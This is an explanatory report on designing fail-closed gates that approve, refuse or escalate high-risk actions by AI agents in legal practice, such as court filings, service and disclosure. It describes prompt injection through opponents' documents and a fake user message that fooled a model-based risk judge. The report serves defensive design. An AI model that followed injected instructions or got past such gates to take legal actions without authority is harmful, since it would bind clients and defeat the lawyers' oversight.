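# Fail-closed gates for high-risk AI actions in legal work

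## Legal actions by AI agents and the security ideas behind a gate

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. In legal work, those tools can search case law, open a client's file, send an email, submit a document to a court or accept the terms of a contract. A gate is a component outside the model that must approve a high-risk action before it can take effect. An action is high-risk if it is hard or impossible to undo and has either legal effect or outside recipients. The gate can allow the action, refuse it or escalate it, which means holding it and referring the decision to a named person with the authority to make it.

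A gate fails closed if it blocks the action whenever a check fails, cannot finish or returns no answer. It fails open if it lets the action through when a check cannot finish. Most of the ideas behind such gates are older than language models. Engineers developed them from the 1970s onwards, first for shared computers and later for company networks.

### From a tool call to a legal act

An agent's model produces text, which by itself changes nothing in the outside world. The agent's developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The surrounding software then runs the named function with the stated parameters and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

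For a court filing, the call might name a function "file document" and give a case number, a document identifier and a type of filing. The document reaches the court only when the software logs in to the court's electronic filing system with the firm's credentials and submits it. Other software can stop the filing between the call and the submission, at a point called the enforcement point. A call that searches the docket has the same form as a call that files to it, so the software will run both in the same way unless someone has programmed it to treat them differently.

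Common standards have made these connections easier to set up. Walker's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* points to the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI systems communicate with one another and with a firm's systems of record (its authoritative databases, such as the register of client matters). One agent can now retrieve a document, analyse it, pass the result to a second agent and trigger a further step without human involvement. Walker notes that a wrongly drafted clause is an inconvenience when a lawyer reads it before the client does, but an agent can also update the contract and email it to the client before anyone at the firm has seen the error.

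### Which legal actions can be undone

A draft has no legal effect while it stays inside the firm. The actions below have legal effect, or at least give something to someone outside the firm, and they vary widely in how far the firm can undo them.

| Action | What it does | The way back | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing outside the firm | Edit or delete the draft | Lost time |
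| Filing | Puts a document on the court's record and gives the other parties notice | File a correction, or ask the court to strike or seal the document | Copies that others have already downloaded |
| Serving | Gives another party formal notice, and may start a period running | Withdraw the paper or serve an amended one | The other side's knowledge of its contents |
| Signing | Commits the signer, or certifies something in the signer's name | Easy until the document leaves the firm; after that, as for filing or acceptance | The signer's responsibility for what went out |
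| Accepting terms | Can bind the client to a contract or settlement | Obtain a release from the other side, or prove a ground such as fraud or mistake | The price of the release, or of the lawsuit |
| Disclosing | Gives an outsider confidential information | Demand return or destruction, with a court order if necessary | What the recipient has read |

The firm can reverse an action entirely on its own only in the first row. In every other row, reversal eventually depends on a judge, an opponent or a counterparty, who may refuse or ask for something in return. Whether the firm can reverse an action alone is a more useful test than whether the action is reversible in principle, since a great deal is reversible in principle with enough time and money.

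Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that nobody can fully reverse, although US federal law softens the consequences. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an inadvertent disclosure in a federal proceeding does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a recipient notified of the privilege claim must return, sequester or destroy the material. These rules largely restore the legal position, but opposing counsel may still remember what they read, such as a settlement figure.

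How hard an action is to undo can also depend on facts that are not in the tool call. Early in a federal case, Rule 41(a)(1) allows a plaintiff to dismiss its own suit by filing a notice, without a judge's order. After a first dismissal, the plaintiff can normally sue again if the limitation period has not run out. If the plaintiff has already dismissed an earlier suit on the same claim, the second notice counts as a decision on the merits, and the plaintiff cannot sue on that claim again. The two notices could have identical wording, and an agent would send them through the same function. A gate therefore needs information about the matter (one client's case or transaction, with its parties, court, documents and responsible lawyers) as well as about the request. Failing to act can also be irreversible if a time limit passes.

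### What law firms use AI for in 2026

Most documented uses of AI in legal work involve research and drafting rather than taking legal actions. The National Association for Law Placement and its foundation surveyed 1,302 people who graduated from law school in 2022, according to The Daily Record's *How are MD attorneys using AI in practices?* (2026). Of those who use AI at work, 57% use it for legal research, 55% to compile and synthesize information and 40% to draft legal documents. 8am, a company that sells software to law firms, reports a similar order for specialised legal tools, with research at 58%, drafting at 49%, summaries at 47% and correspondence at 43%. 8am's "2026" figures come from a survey conducted from 19 September to 18 October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026).

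Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports double-digit percentage growth in some uses of AI, including preparing court filings. But preparing a filing is still drafting, and consultant Jen Leonard told Law360 that most lawyers keep to "surface level" tasks such as summarizing documents or polishing emails.

Figures for overall AI adoption vary so widely that they are hard to use. Curl, in *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, cites a Thomson Reuters finding that 28% of law firms actively use AI and a finding by the software company Clio that 79% of legal professionals use it in their firms. Part of the gap may come from counting firms in one case and people in the other. Curl also interviewed ten lawyers at seven of the 20 highest-ranked US firms, and many described cautious adoption. More recently, Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than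 Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports a finding by the publisher Best Lawyers that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share was 56%.

Far fewer lawyers and organizations use AI agents than use generative AI, which includes any tool that writes text on request. *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*, by Furman, reports that only 15% of the more than 1,500 organizations Thomson Reuters surveyed for its 2026 report said they already used agentic AI, and nearly a third had no plans to. In a Bloomberg Law survey from the previous year, about 5% of lawyers had used AI agents for work, including 12% of in-house counsel and 4% of law-firm attorneys, and more than half did not know what an agent was, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agentic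 AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025). The two surveys do not show that use tripled, because Thomson Reuters surveyed organizations, including tax firms and government bodies, rather than individual lawyers. Neither percentage separates agents that sort incoming mail from agents that file motions, so the surveys do not show how often agents perform high-risk actions.

Vendors describe more advanced uses. In a buyer's guide, 8am says that forward-thinking practices are shifting to autonomous agents that handle complex legal workflows in the background. Glade's *Legal Tech AI Automation Trends June 2026* (2026) describes software that takes data from client documents and enters it in the right fields of a petition, without a paralegal typing each line. These are marketing claims, and neither is evidence that an agent submitted anything to a court on its own. Still,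 Glade's example shows where the gap between preparing and filing is narrowing, because an agent that has completed a petition needs only one more tool call to file it.

Some lawyers object specifically to that last step. One at a US firm told Thomson Reuters that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far", but had no objection to prompting a model and reviewing the result. Review can also fail. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge after submitting error-ridden documents. A gate that checks authority, matter, consent and timing would not have helped, because an authorized filing can still be full of invented citations.

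Research on legal agents agrees with the surveys. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems into legal search, litigation, compliance, advisory and transactional work, and administrative tasks. It attributes the advantage of agents over plain models to planning, memory and the use of tools such as legal databases. It lists the core litigation tasks as predicting outcomes, drafting motions and briefs, and simulating trials or mediations. For accountability, it relies on a human as final arbiter, which leaves open how the software ensures that the human is asked.

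### The reference monitor and its successors

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences until then had formed a barrier around the machine and its users, which could not protect against someone who already had a legitimate account. An AI agent inside a law firm poses much the same problem, because it has a login and a reason to be there, and the risk comes from what it does with that access.

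In 1972, the Air Force's planners proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top and permitted operations in the cells. In a legal version, the agent would have a row, the docket of a given case would have a column, and the cell where they meet might contain "read" but not "file".

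The planners set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, because whoever can alter the checker can alter its answers.
- The system must invoke it every time, without exceptions for trusted programs.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

They found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but much of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the checker either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The same objection applies even more strongly to any plan to have a large language model check its own actions.

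Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the field's best-known list of design principles, two of which bear directly on gates. One of them, fail-safe defaults, means that a system should deny access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a designer who leaves a case out of a list of permissions will soon hear about it, because the system refuses something legitimate and a user complains. A case left out of a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed, because the system allows something it should have blocked. A law firm can list either the filings an agent may make or the filings it may not make, but the list of prohibited filings will always be incomplete.

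Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change. For instance, if a client dismisses the firm at noon, an approval from that morning is no longer valid.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also includes a forerunner of escalation called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. They use "principal" to mean the entity in the computer system that holds the authorizations, whereas in law, and in the discussion of agents here, the principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts.

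Zero trust applies these principles to networks. It holds that no request should be trusted because of where it comes from or what someone approved earlier. The standard account, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organizations to assume that an attacker is already present and to evaluate each access request, whether it comes from a person or from software. It compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the departure area beyond it is trusted. NIST recommends keeping this area of implicit trust as small as possible, with the checkpoint close to what it protects, because a checkpoint cannot apply rules to anything that happens beyond it. For an agent that can file, this means placing a check directly in front of the filing account. If the only check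 happens when the agent logs in to the firm's network in the morning, all of that day's filings are trusted without further checks.

NIST divides the work among three components. The policy engine uses the organization's rules and outside information to grant, deny or revoke access. The policy administrator carries out that decision by generating any credential the requester needs and instructing the policy enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection to the resource. In a gate for legal actions, the policy engine's counterpart reaches the verdict. The administrator's counterpart issues a permit, which is a single-use, expiring authorization for one exact action, and the enforcement point submits nothing without one. NIST allows a single program to do the first two jobs, but for a law firm it is important that the agent does none of the three.

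NIST's model fits a legal gate imperfectly because it grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently" rather than immediately before a transaction. That may be tolerable for reading a database. In one session with a court's filing system, however, an agent could file in ten cases for ten clients, and approving the session would give little assurance about the tenth filing. A legal gate therefore has to evaluate each action separately. It also needs facts that ordinary access control seldom deals with, such as whether a client agreed to a particular settlement. NIST observes that an organization cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, so the gate cannot control a document once it has reached the court or the opponent.

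### Why instructions in a prompt are not a gate

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to write the restriction into its prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. A firm might write "never file anything without a partner's approval". This instruction probably reduces the number of bad requests and is worth including, but it does not create an enforcement point. The model receives it as text, alongside the client's documents, the opponent's emails and the results of earlier tool calls, and its next output depends on all of them. The model might treat a partner's "looks good" about one draft as approval of another, or follow a contrary instruction that an opponent has hidden in a document, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. If the model then outputs a request to file, the surrounding software runs it like any other.

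The prompt instruction does badly on all three of the 1972 requirements. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can interfere with the instruction's effect. Nothing forces the model to apply the instruction on every call. And nobody can test a large model thoroughly enough to be sure how it will respond to an unfamiliar set of papers.

Models follow instructions better every year, and that may well be enough for reversible work. For filings, even a low failure rate is a concern. A model that respected the restriction 999 times in 1,000 would still make about ten unauthorized filings in 10,000 attempts, and the firm could not tell in advance which ten.

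Written office policies have a similar weakness. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article published under the name of the legal software company Filevine, recommends a hard rule that no agent may email a client, opposing counsel or the court without "a human release click". The rule is sensible and close to what a gate does, but in a policy manual it binds only the people who read the manual. To bind the agent, the firm has to keep the email and filing credentials out of the agent's reach and put them behind software that blocks emails and filings until a person has clicked to release them.

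### Two examples

Both examples are invented, and both take place in US federal court.

In the first, a party serves a motion for sanctions on its opponent on Monday 2 March 2026. An AI agent working for that party's lawyers tries to file the motion with the court on Friday 20 March.

In the second, a court enters judgment on 2 March 2026 in a civil case between private parties, and the notice of appeal is due on 1 April.

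## How the gate turns a proposed action into a decision

In the first example, the AI agent's model outputs a tool call on 20 March that names a filing function, a case number and a document. Before anything reaches the court, the gate has to hold the call, work out what it would do, collect the relevant facts and decide whether to allow it. The gate should refuse this call because the party served its motion only 18 days earlier, and federal procedure normally gives the opponent 21 days to withdraw the paper that the motion attacks.

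### From a tool call to a typed request

A developer intercepts tool calls by adding a hook, which is code that runs before every call and can stop it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists working hooks for five agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangChain and Claude Code.

The gate then translates the call into a typed request, a form with a fixed set of fields that each accept only one kind of value. For the sanctions motion, the form might look like this:

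| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | File a motion for sanctions | The agent picks it from a fixed list |
| Matter | The client's case, with its docket number | The agent names it, and the gate looks it up in the matter register |
| Document | The motion, with a fingerprint of the exact file | The gate computes the fingerprint from the file's contents |
| Recipient | The federal court hearing the case | The gate takes it from the matter register |
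| Time | 20 March 2026, 10:15 | The gate reads its own clock |

The agent supplies as little information as possible. The gate takes even the agent's identity from its login credential, and the form has no field for the agent's reasons. The gate is safer without them, because a model misled by an opponent's document may well produce convincing reasons for the action it proposes.

The gate also has to check what the names in a request refer to. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested several ways of checking the file changes that a coding agent proposes. One checker compared only the stated file path with a list of permitted paths, and it missed all 12 cases in which the path was a link to a file elsewhere. A legal gate that checked only the file name "motion-final.pdf" would have the same weakness, because the file with that name could be a different draft.

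### Assigning a risk class

A firm could sort actions into three classes. Routine actions, such as research and internal drafting, would run without a permit, while high-risk actions would need one. Actions in the highest class would also need a responsible lawyer to approve the exact action beforehand, so a general instruction to "handle the filings in this case" would not be enough.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a risk rating should take into account the kind of action, the sensitivity of the resource, signs that untrusted text has influenced the agent, the chain of delegation behind the request, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. The kind of action and the resource suit a fixed table because the gate can read both from the typed request. The other factors vary from call to call, so they work better as reasons for extra review.

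The receiving system can also help classify an action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a framework in which a website declares how risky and how reversible each of its actions is. AgentBound combines that declaration conservatively with the limits on the agent's access and the owner's rules. If a court's filing system published such a declaration, a firm could use it to raise an action's class, but should not let an outside party lower it.

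The gate puts any action of unknown type into the highest class. If it treated missing entries as routine, and a software vendor added a function for submitting proposed orders before anyone at the firm had updated the table, the agent could submit those orders to the court without any checks.

Facts about the matter can also raise an action's class. For example, a plaintiff's second notice of dismissal would go in the highest class if there is a record of an earlier dismissal.

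### The decision rule

The gate retrieves these facts itself from the systems of record. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an authorization can rest on current information, including approvals, obligations and the state of the target. In a law firm, this information comes from the matter register, the record of the client's instructions and the court's docket. The gate checks these sources when the agent makes the request, and does not rely on what the agent read in them earlier.

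The gate then runs four checks, on identity, matter, consent and timing. Each returns true, false or unknown. False means the records contradict the request, while unknown means the records do not settle the question or the gate could not obtain them.

```
decide(request):
    risk = risk_table.lookup(request.action)
    if risk is missing:
        risk = HIGHEST
    if risk is ROUTINE:
        return ALLOW                  # no permit needed

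    facts = fetch_from_systems_of_record(request)
    risk  = higher_of(risk, risk_shown_by(facts))

    checks = [ identity(request, facts),
               matter(request, facts),
               consent(request, facts, risk),
               timing(request, facts) ]

    if any check is FALSE:
        return REFUSE
    if any check is UNKNOWN:
        if a named person can supply every missing fact:
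            return ESCALATE
        return REFUSE
    if all four checks are TRUE:
        return ALLOW, with a permit for this exact request
    return REFUSE
```

Four checks that each return true, false or unknown give 81 possible combinations. Only four trues produce a permit. The 65 combinations with at least one false lead to refusal. The remaining 15 have no false but at least one unknown, and only these can reach a person. The last line of the pseudocode catches a faulty check that returns anything other than the three permitted values.

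In the sanctions example, suppose the agent is authorized, the case is the right one, and the partner has approved the motion. Timing is still false, so the gate refuses and gives the reason. If the docket and the firm's records contained no date of service, timing would be unknown, and the gate could escalate to the paralegal who served the papers.

The order of the tests matters. If the agent has chosen the wrong case and the client has not consented, asking for consent is pointless because the gate must refuse the filing anyway.

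Some checks may not apply to a given action. For instance, a routine notice of a lawyer's new address may not need the client's specific consent. In that case, a written rule should make the consent check return true. Zabolotnii's design similarly counts an inapplicable check as passed only if the current policy records its scope and the reason for leaving it out.

When a person answers, the gate adds the new fact to its inputs and runs the checks again before deciding whether to release the action, because something else may have changed in the meantime. It also reruns the checks if anyone changes the request. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows that when one control corrects an action, it can invalidate a check the action has already passed. In Besanson's example, a purchasing system corrects a wrong unit price after the order has passed its spending-limit check, and the new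 total can exceed the agent's limit. In legal work, a tool that swaps an exhibit for a redacted version creates a document that the client may never have approved. Besanson's remedy is to repeat every check on the final version.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is a published specification for this kind of gate. Its author, Uchibeke, founded the company that develops the working reference version. The gate is designed to be deterministic, meaning that it applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict for the same inputs.

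A passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action and the fields that a request must include. Uchibeke writes the gate as a function:

`authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`

Here T is the tool call, P is the passport, Π is the policy pack, D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate), and L is a signed log entry. The function must return a decision for every valid input, and always the same decision for the same inputs. It must deny the call if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable, prevent the call from running unless the decision is "allow", and log every decision.

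The algorithm goes through these steps in order:

1. If the passport is not active, deny.
2. If the passport does not list the requested capability, deny.
3. Find the policy pack for that capability. If there is none, deny.
4. If the agent's assurance level, a grade for how thoroughly someone has verified its identity, is below the pack's minimum, deny.
5. Test each rule in the pack. If any rule's condition for denial is met, deny and give that rule's code.
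6. If the passport requires approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

The sixth step is in the specification but was not yet in the reference version when Uchibeke published the paper in March 2026, so firms that needed human approval had to build it into their own applications. Even as specified, the step depends on a fixed setting in the passport, not on whether a fact is missing. If a required field is absent, the gate denies the call, so a filing with no recorded consent would fail without anyone asking the client.

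The second and third steps deny any action that nobody has explicitly permitted. Inside a policy pack, however, an action goes through unless a rule denies it, so the pack has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. Wording a rule to deny anything not on an approved list can reduce this problem. One of Uchibeke's sample rules does this for payment currencies, and a legal pack could do the same for types of filing.

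The rules can only compare values and test whether a value is in a list. They contain no loops and look nothing up while they run, so evaluation always finishes. A gate for court filings would have to retrieve the date of service and the current time first and pass both to the rules. Uchibeke acknowledges that the language handles some combined conditions poorly, such as a manager's approval plus a matching jurisdiction plus a limit based on a 30-day average. Legal conditions often combine requirements in this way. The published library had 21 policy packs, including one for legal work, which covered contract review.

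No attacker got past the strictest policy in a public hacking contest, but the design's guarantees depend on the agent framework calling the hook every time.

### The Command Gate and AgentTrust

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory propose a stricter separation between the model and its tools, using a component they call the Command Gate. The model may only propose an action from a finite list, with parameters of specified types. A checker that contains no language model then applies a function that maps the action, its parameters and the context to "allow" or "deny". If the result is "allow", trusted software builds the tool call.

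Unlike the Open Agent Passport, where the model writes the call and the hook lets it through, the Command Gate never has the model write the call to a privileged tool. This removes one source of error for legal work, because the software that files the document works from the same typed request that the gate approved. An action not on the list cannot run, whereas the decision rule above would put it in the highest class, and it might still reach a lawyer.

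Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can cause a denied or unlisted action to run. Most of this guarantee comes from those two assumptions, but the theorem is still useful because it holds for any text the model might produce, including text that an attacker controls. It covers only authorization, and they acknowledge that a user who is allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones.

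The Command Gate has no "escalate" verdict, but a policy can require the user's confirmation as a separate action. In one sample policy, an agent that has just read untrusted material cannot open confidential files until the user confirms. A firm could apply the same rule after its agent reads an email from opposing counsel.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system with four verdicts: allow, warn, review and block. "Review" holds the action for a person or a second check. "Warn" lets the action run and alerts the operator. Yang's later paper calls a warning a "soft, fully reversible signal", but the action itself may not be reversible. In legal work, "warn" is a form of "allow", since the court would already have a filing by the time a lawyer read the warning about it.

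A second problem is that AgentTrust, by default, allows an action if no rule matches and no risk pattern appears, although it sends the action for review if an internal error occurs. Its 170 rules deal mainly with threats to computer systems, such as destructive commands and exposed passwords, so a premature sanctions motion would probably match none of them and go through. A firm can change the default to review, and would have to do so for high-risk legal actions.

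### Why every check must pass

Many automated systems add up points instead of requiring every check to pass. Suppose a gate gives 25 points for each of the four checks and allows anything that scores at least 75. The sanctions motion would earn 75 points for identity, matter and consent, and the gate would let it be filed three days before the 21 days were up. The points for the partner's approval would make up for the failed timing check, even though that approval has no bearing on whether the opponent has had its time.

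*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) makes this argument formally. Lavi defines a set of required conditions, each either met or not, and allows an action only if it meets all of them. A scoring system instead allows an action if its weighted total reaches a threshold. To show that the two differ, Lavi constructs an action that fails one condition but scores highly enough on everything else to reach the threshold. His example is an online platform that suspends a user's account because several signals look suspicious, although nobody has verified the context. He concludes that no choice of weights can stop such actions from passing unless the score becomes a set of hard requirements.

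That conclusion holds for most scores but not for every choice of weights. The proof assumes that the remaining signals can reach the threshold, and sometimes they cannot. Besanson reports a counterexample that a reviewer raised against an earlier draft of his paper. In it, three checks are worth one point each and the threshold is 2.5. An action that fails one check can score at most 2, so the gate always stops it.

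According to Besanson, a scoring system can let through an action that has failed a check if, and only if, the threshold is no higher than the combined weight of all the checks except the one with the smallest weight. With four checks at 25 points each, that combined weight is 75, so a threshold of 75 lets through an action that fails one check, while a threshold of 76 makes every check mandatory.

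Unequal weights make the mistake easier to miss. If identity is worth 40 points, matter 30, consent 20 and timing 10, a threshold of 85 looks strict and stops any action that fails one of the first three checks, but an action that fails only on timing scores 90 and goes through.

Zabolotnii derives the corresponding condition for systems that add up risk and refuse an action when the total reaches a threshold. If each risk signal is either on or off, and each can occur alone, such a system makes the same decisions as a set of mandatory checks exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. He found a published example that breaks this condition in a software vendor's introductory documentation, which combined three probabilities with a threshold of 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for login credentials scored 0.38 and was neither quarantined nor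 reviewed.

Zabolotnii used that vendor's weights to score 63 file changes that a gate for coding agents should have blocked. The score let 56 through. After he adjusted the weights and threshold with hindsight, it made the same decision as the mandatory checks in every case. The cases were artificial, and he had used them to improve the detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how often deployed systems fail. They do show that a score is safe only when its settings prevent passes on other checks from offsetting a failure on a mandatory one. A firm that needs such settings might as well write the mandatory checks as explicit requirements. A lawyer can read them, a later change to one weight cannot disable them unnoticed, and each refusal identifies the check that failed.

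*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) permits a weighted sum of scores only after the mandatory checks have passed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses risk scores to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs further approval or more detailed logging. For example, an unusually large number of filings in one afternoon might justify asking a partner for approval, even if each filing is permitted.

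### Fixed rules and model-based judges

The checks described so far are fixed rules. The alternative is a model-based judge, a second language model that reads the proposed action and its context and recommends whether to allow it.

The argument for rules is that persuasion cannot change their result. Bhattarai and Vu argue that prompt injection can also mislead a second model that guards the first, if it reads the same text, because an attacker can imitate anything in that text, including trusted instructions. They only sketch a proof and do not estimate how often such attacks succeed. Zabolotnii cites a test that gives some idea of the frequency. A research team used a model to score the danger of each tool call from 0 to 10 and held every call that scored 3 or more for a human to decide. When the team inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of one harmful action fell from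 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs it fell below the threshold of 3.

But rules miss cases that their writers didn't anticipate. Zabolotnii had a model from another company write new test cases without seeing his gate, and the gate let through 35 of 79 harmful changes. Some of these were outside what its detectors were meant to catch, and two were faults in the test setup. Without them, it still missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter. The best-tuned risk score missed exactly the same cases because it relied on the same detectors.

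In a second paper, *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) argues that more rules will not always help. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief collecting passwords may type the same command, and no rule that reads only the command can tell them apart. When Yang added a set of rules and tested them on new cases, overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56% but did not change in three categories that depended mostly on intent. Four model-based judges did far better on the same cases, scoring between 83.6% and 85.2%, but still got roughly one verdict in six wrong.

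Yang's result applies less directly to a legal gate than it appears to, because his rules examine the text of a command, whereas a legal gate can also consult the firm's records. For example, the litigation history is enough to distinguish the two identically worded notices of dismissal. With a better database, the gate could resolve many questions that seem to require a judge to interpret context.

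### Combining rules with a model

Adding a model as a judge can also make the gate less accurate. When the first version of AgentTrust consulted a model on every action that the rules had not blocked, and took the more severe verdict, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% and overall accuracy fell to 88.0%. The second version uses the model's verdict only if its confidence is high enough. On a set of 630 test actions, it missed 0.9% of threats, compared with 6.1% for rules alone, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%. Yang ran these tests on curated examples, so the rates may differ in daily use.

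Zabolotnii sets a useful limit on what any model may do in such a combination. A model's low confidence can reduce the agent's freedom to act, but its high confidence cannot replace a required check, and no model can authorize a consequential action. In a legal gate, the model would read the request after all four checks had returned true. It could change "allow" to "escalate", for instance if the motion named a different defendant from the one on the docket, but it could never change "refuse" to "allow". An attacker who fooled the model could therefore do only what the rules already permitted.

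Yang's judge can likewise only make the rules' verdict stricter. The protection is weaker there, because the rules allow most actions they do not recognize. If the judge also wrongly allows such an action, the action runs. Yang's second version turns some of the judge's verdicts into new permanent rules. A law firm would be sensible to have a lawyer approve each new rule before it takes effect, since a mistaken rule would repeat its error in every case.

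Some questions can't be settled by checking the rules or the firm's records. A gate can look up whether a cited case exists, but checking whether the case supports the sentence that cites it requires reading, which a model can do with some risk of error. It takes legal judgment to decide whether the whole argument is sound, whether a settlement is wise, or whether a sanctions motion is a fair response to misconduct or just a way to pressure the other side. Competent lawyers may disagree on these questions.

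Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves the judgment about a paper's legal arguments to whoever signs or files it, who certifies that they are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. A gate can confirm that a named lawyer reviewed and approved the exact version of a motion being filed, but not that the lawyer was right.

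## Checking who is acting and on whose authority

When a partner hands a motion to a paralegal and says "file this today", both of them know who is asking, who will do it and which paper they mean. A gate receives a tool call from a program and has to establish the same facts from records. Its identity check answers four questions:

1. Which software is making the request?
2. Which person is it working for?
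3. What may that person do in this case?
4. Did someone with the necessary authority pass it to the agent for this task?

### What a login proves

A correct login proves only that someone or something presented the right credentials for an account. A login to the agent's own account identifies the software, but a login to a partner's account could come from the partner, a secretary or an agent. Neither login shows whether the partner may file in this case, or whether anyone asked the agent to file this motion.

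*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, starts from the same distinction. It is a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. The draft deals with failures that involve no break-in. Every credential is valid and every component works as designed, but the reason for the agent's authority has changed or disappeared.

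Many organizations make even the software hard to identify. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people commonly give agents their own personal or company credentials. Others run an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account. If an associate did either, the log would show the associate filing the sanctions motion even if the agent did it. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who performed an action.

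### Delegating a task step by step

The agent first needs a credential of its own. Developers often use an API key instead, a fixed string that works like a password for software. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any program that obtains it can use it, and that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo favour short-lived credentials tied to the user or system that operates the agent. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes stolen tokens harder to use, because whoever presents a token must also prove they hold a matching secret key.

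The second step is a token, a signed statement that the agent presents with its request. For the sanctions motion, a simplified token might contain:

```
working for:  the associate
agent:        the firm's filing agent
granted by:   the partner
may do:       file a motion for sanctions
matter:       the client's case
expires:      20 March 2026, 18:00
```

Because the token names the agent and the associate separately, the log can record which program acted and for whom. OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, has supported this since 2020. Its Token Exchange extension has one field for the person and another for the program acting for them. Unlike the gate's permit, which covers one exact action, the token covers a task.

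Authority may only shrink as people pass it on. Let P be the filings the partner may make, A the filings the partner has authorized the associate to make, and G the filings the associate has authorized the agent to make. Then

G ⊆ A ⊆ P

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose the partner may file in 40 cases and gives the associate authority over motions in three of them. The associate can let the agent file one motion in one of the three. A token for a fourth case is invalid, even though the partner could file there. The gate has to verify every link, since Bucci and colleagues note that limits set at the start of a chain do not carry over automatically.

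Bucci and colleagues also count it as a failure to forbid the associate to delegate at all, because people who cannot delegate part of their authority tend to share their credentials, which passes on all of it.

Valid grants of authority can be dangerous in combination. One lawyer might let the agent read a client's confidential file, while another lets it email opposing counsel. Neither has agreed to send the file to opposing counsel, but the agent can now do so. For high-risk actions, the gate can require a single grant that covers the document, the action and the recipient.

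The expiry time limits how long anyone can use a forgotten or stolen token. But authority should end when the reason for it ends, and a fixed expiry time only roughly approximates that. If the opponent withdraws the challenged paper at 09:00, there is no longer any reason to seek sanctions, but the token remains valid for another nine hours. Bucci and colleagues call an action taken in that interval "ghost execution".

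The partner or the associate can revoke the authority before it expires. Revocation works only if the gate checks the token's current status for every request, because a revoked token's signature and expiry time still look correct. Even then, the authority can be revoked after the check but before the filing goes through. No design removes that gap, but the gate can shorten it by checking as late as possible.

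A delegation also needs someone who can revoke it. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a delegation can still authorize, redirect or cancel the action. Current authorization frameworks have no signal for this, according to the draft. If a sole practitioner falls seriously ill on Thursday, their agent may still have valid tokens on Friday. A firm could link tokens to its leave records and ask for fresh confirmation of older grants, but these checks would still miss an illness that nobody has reported.

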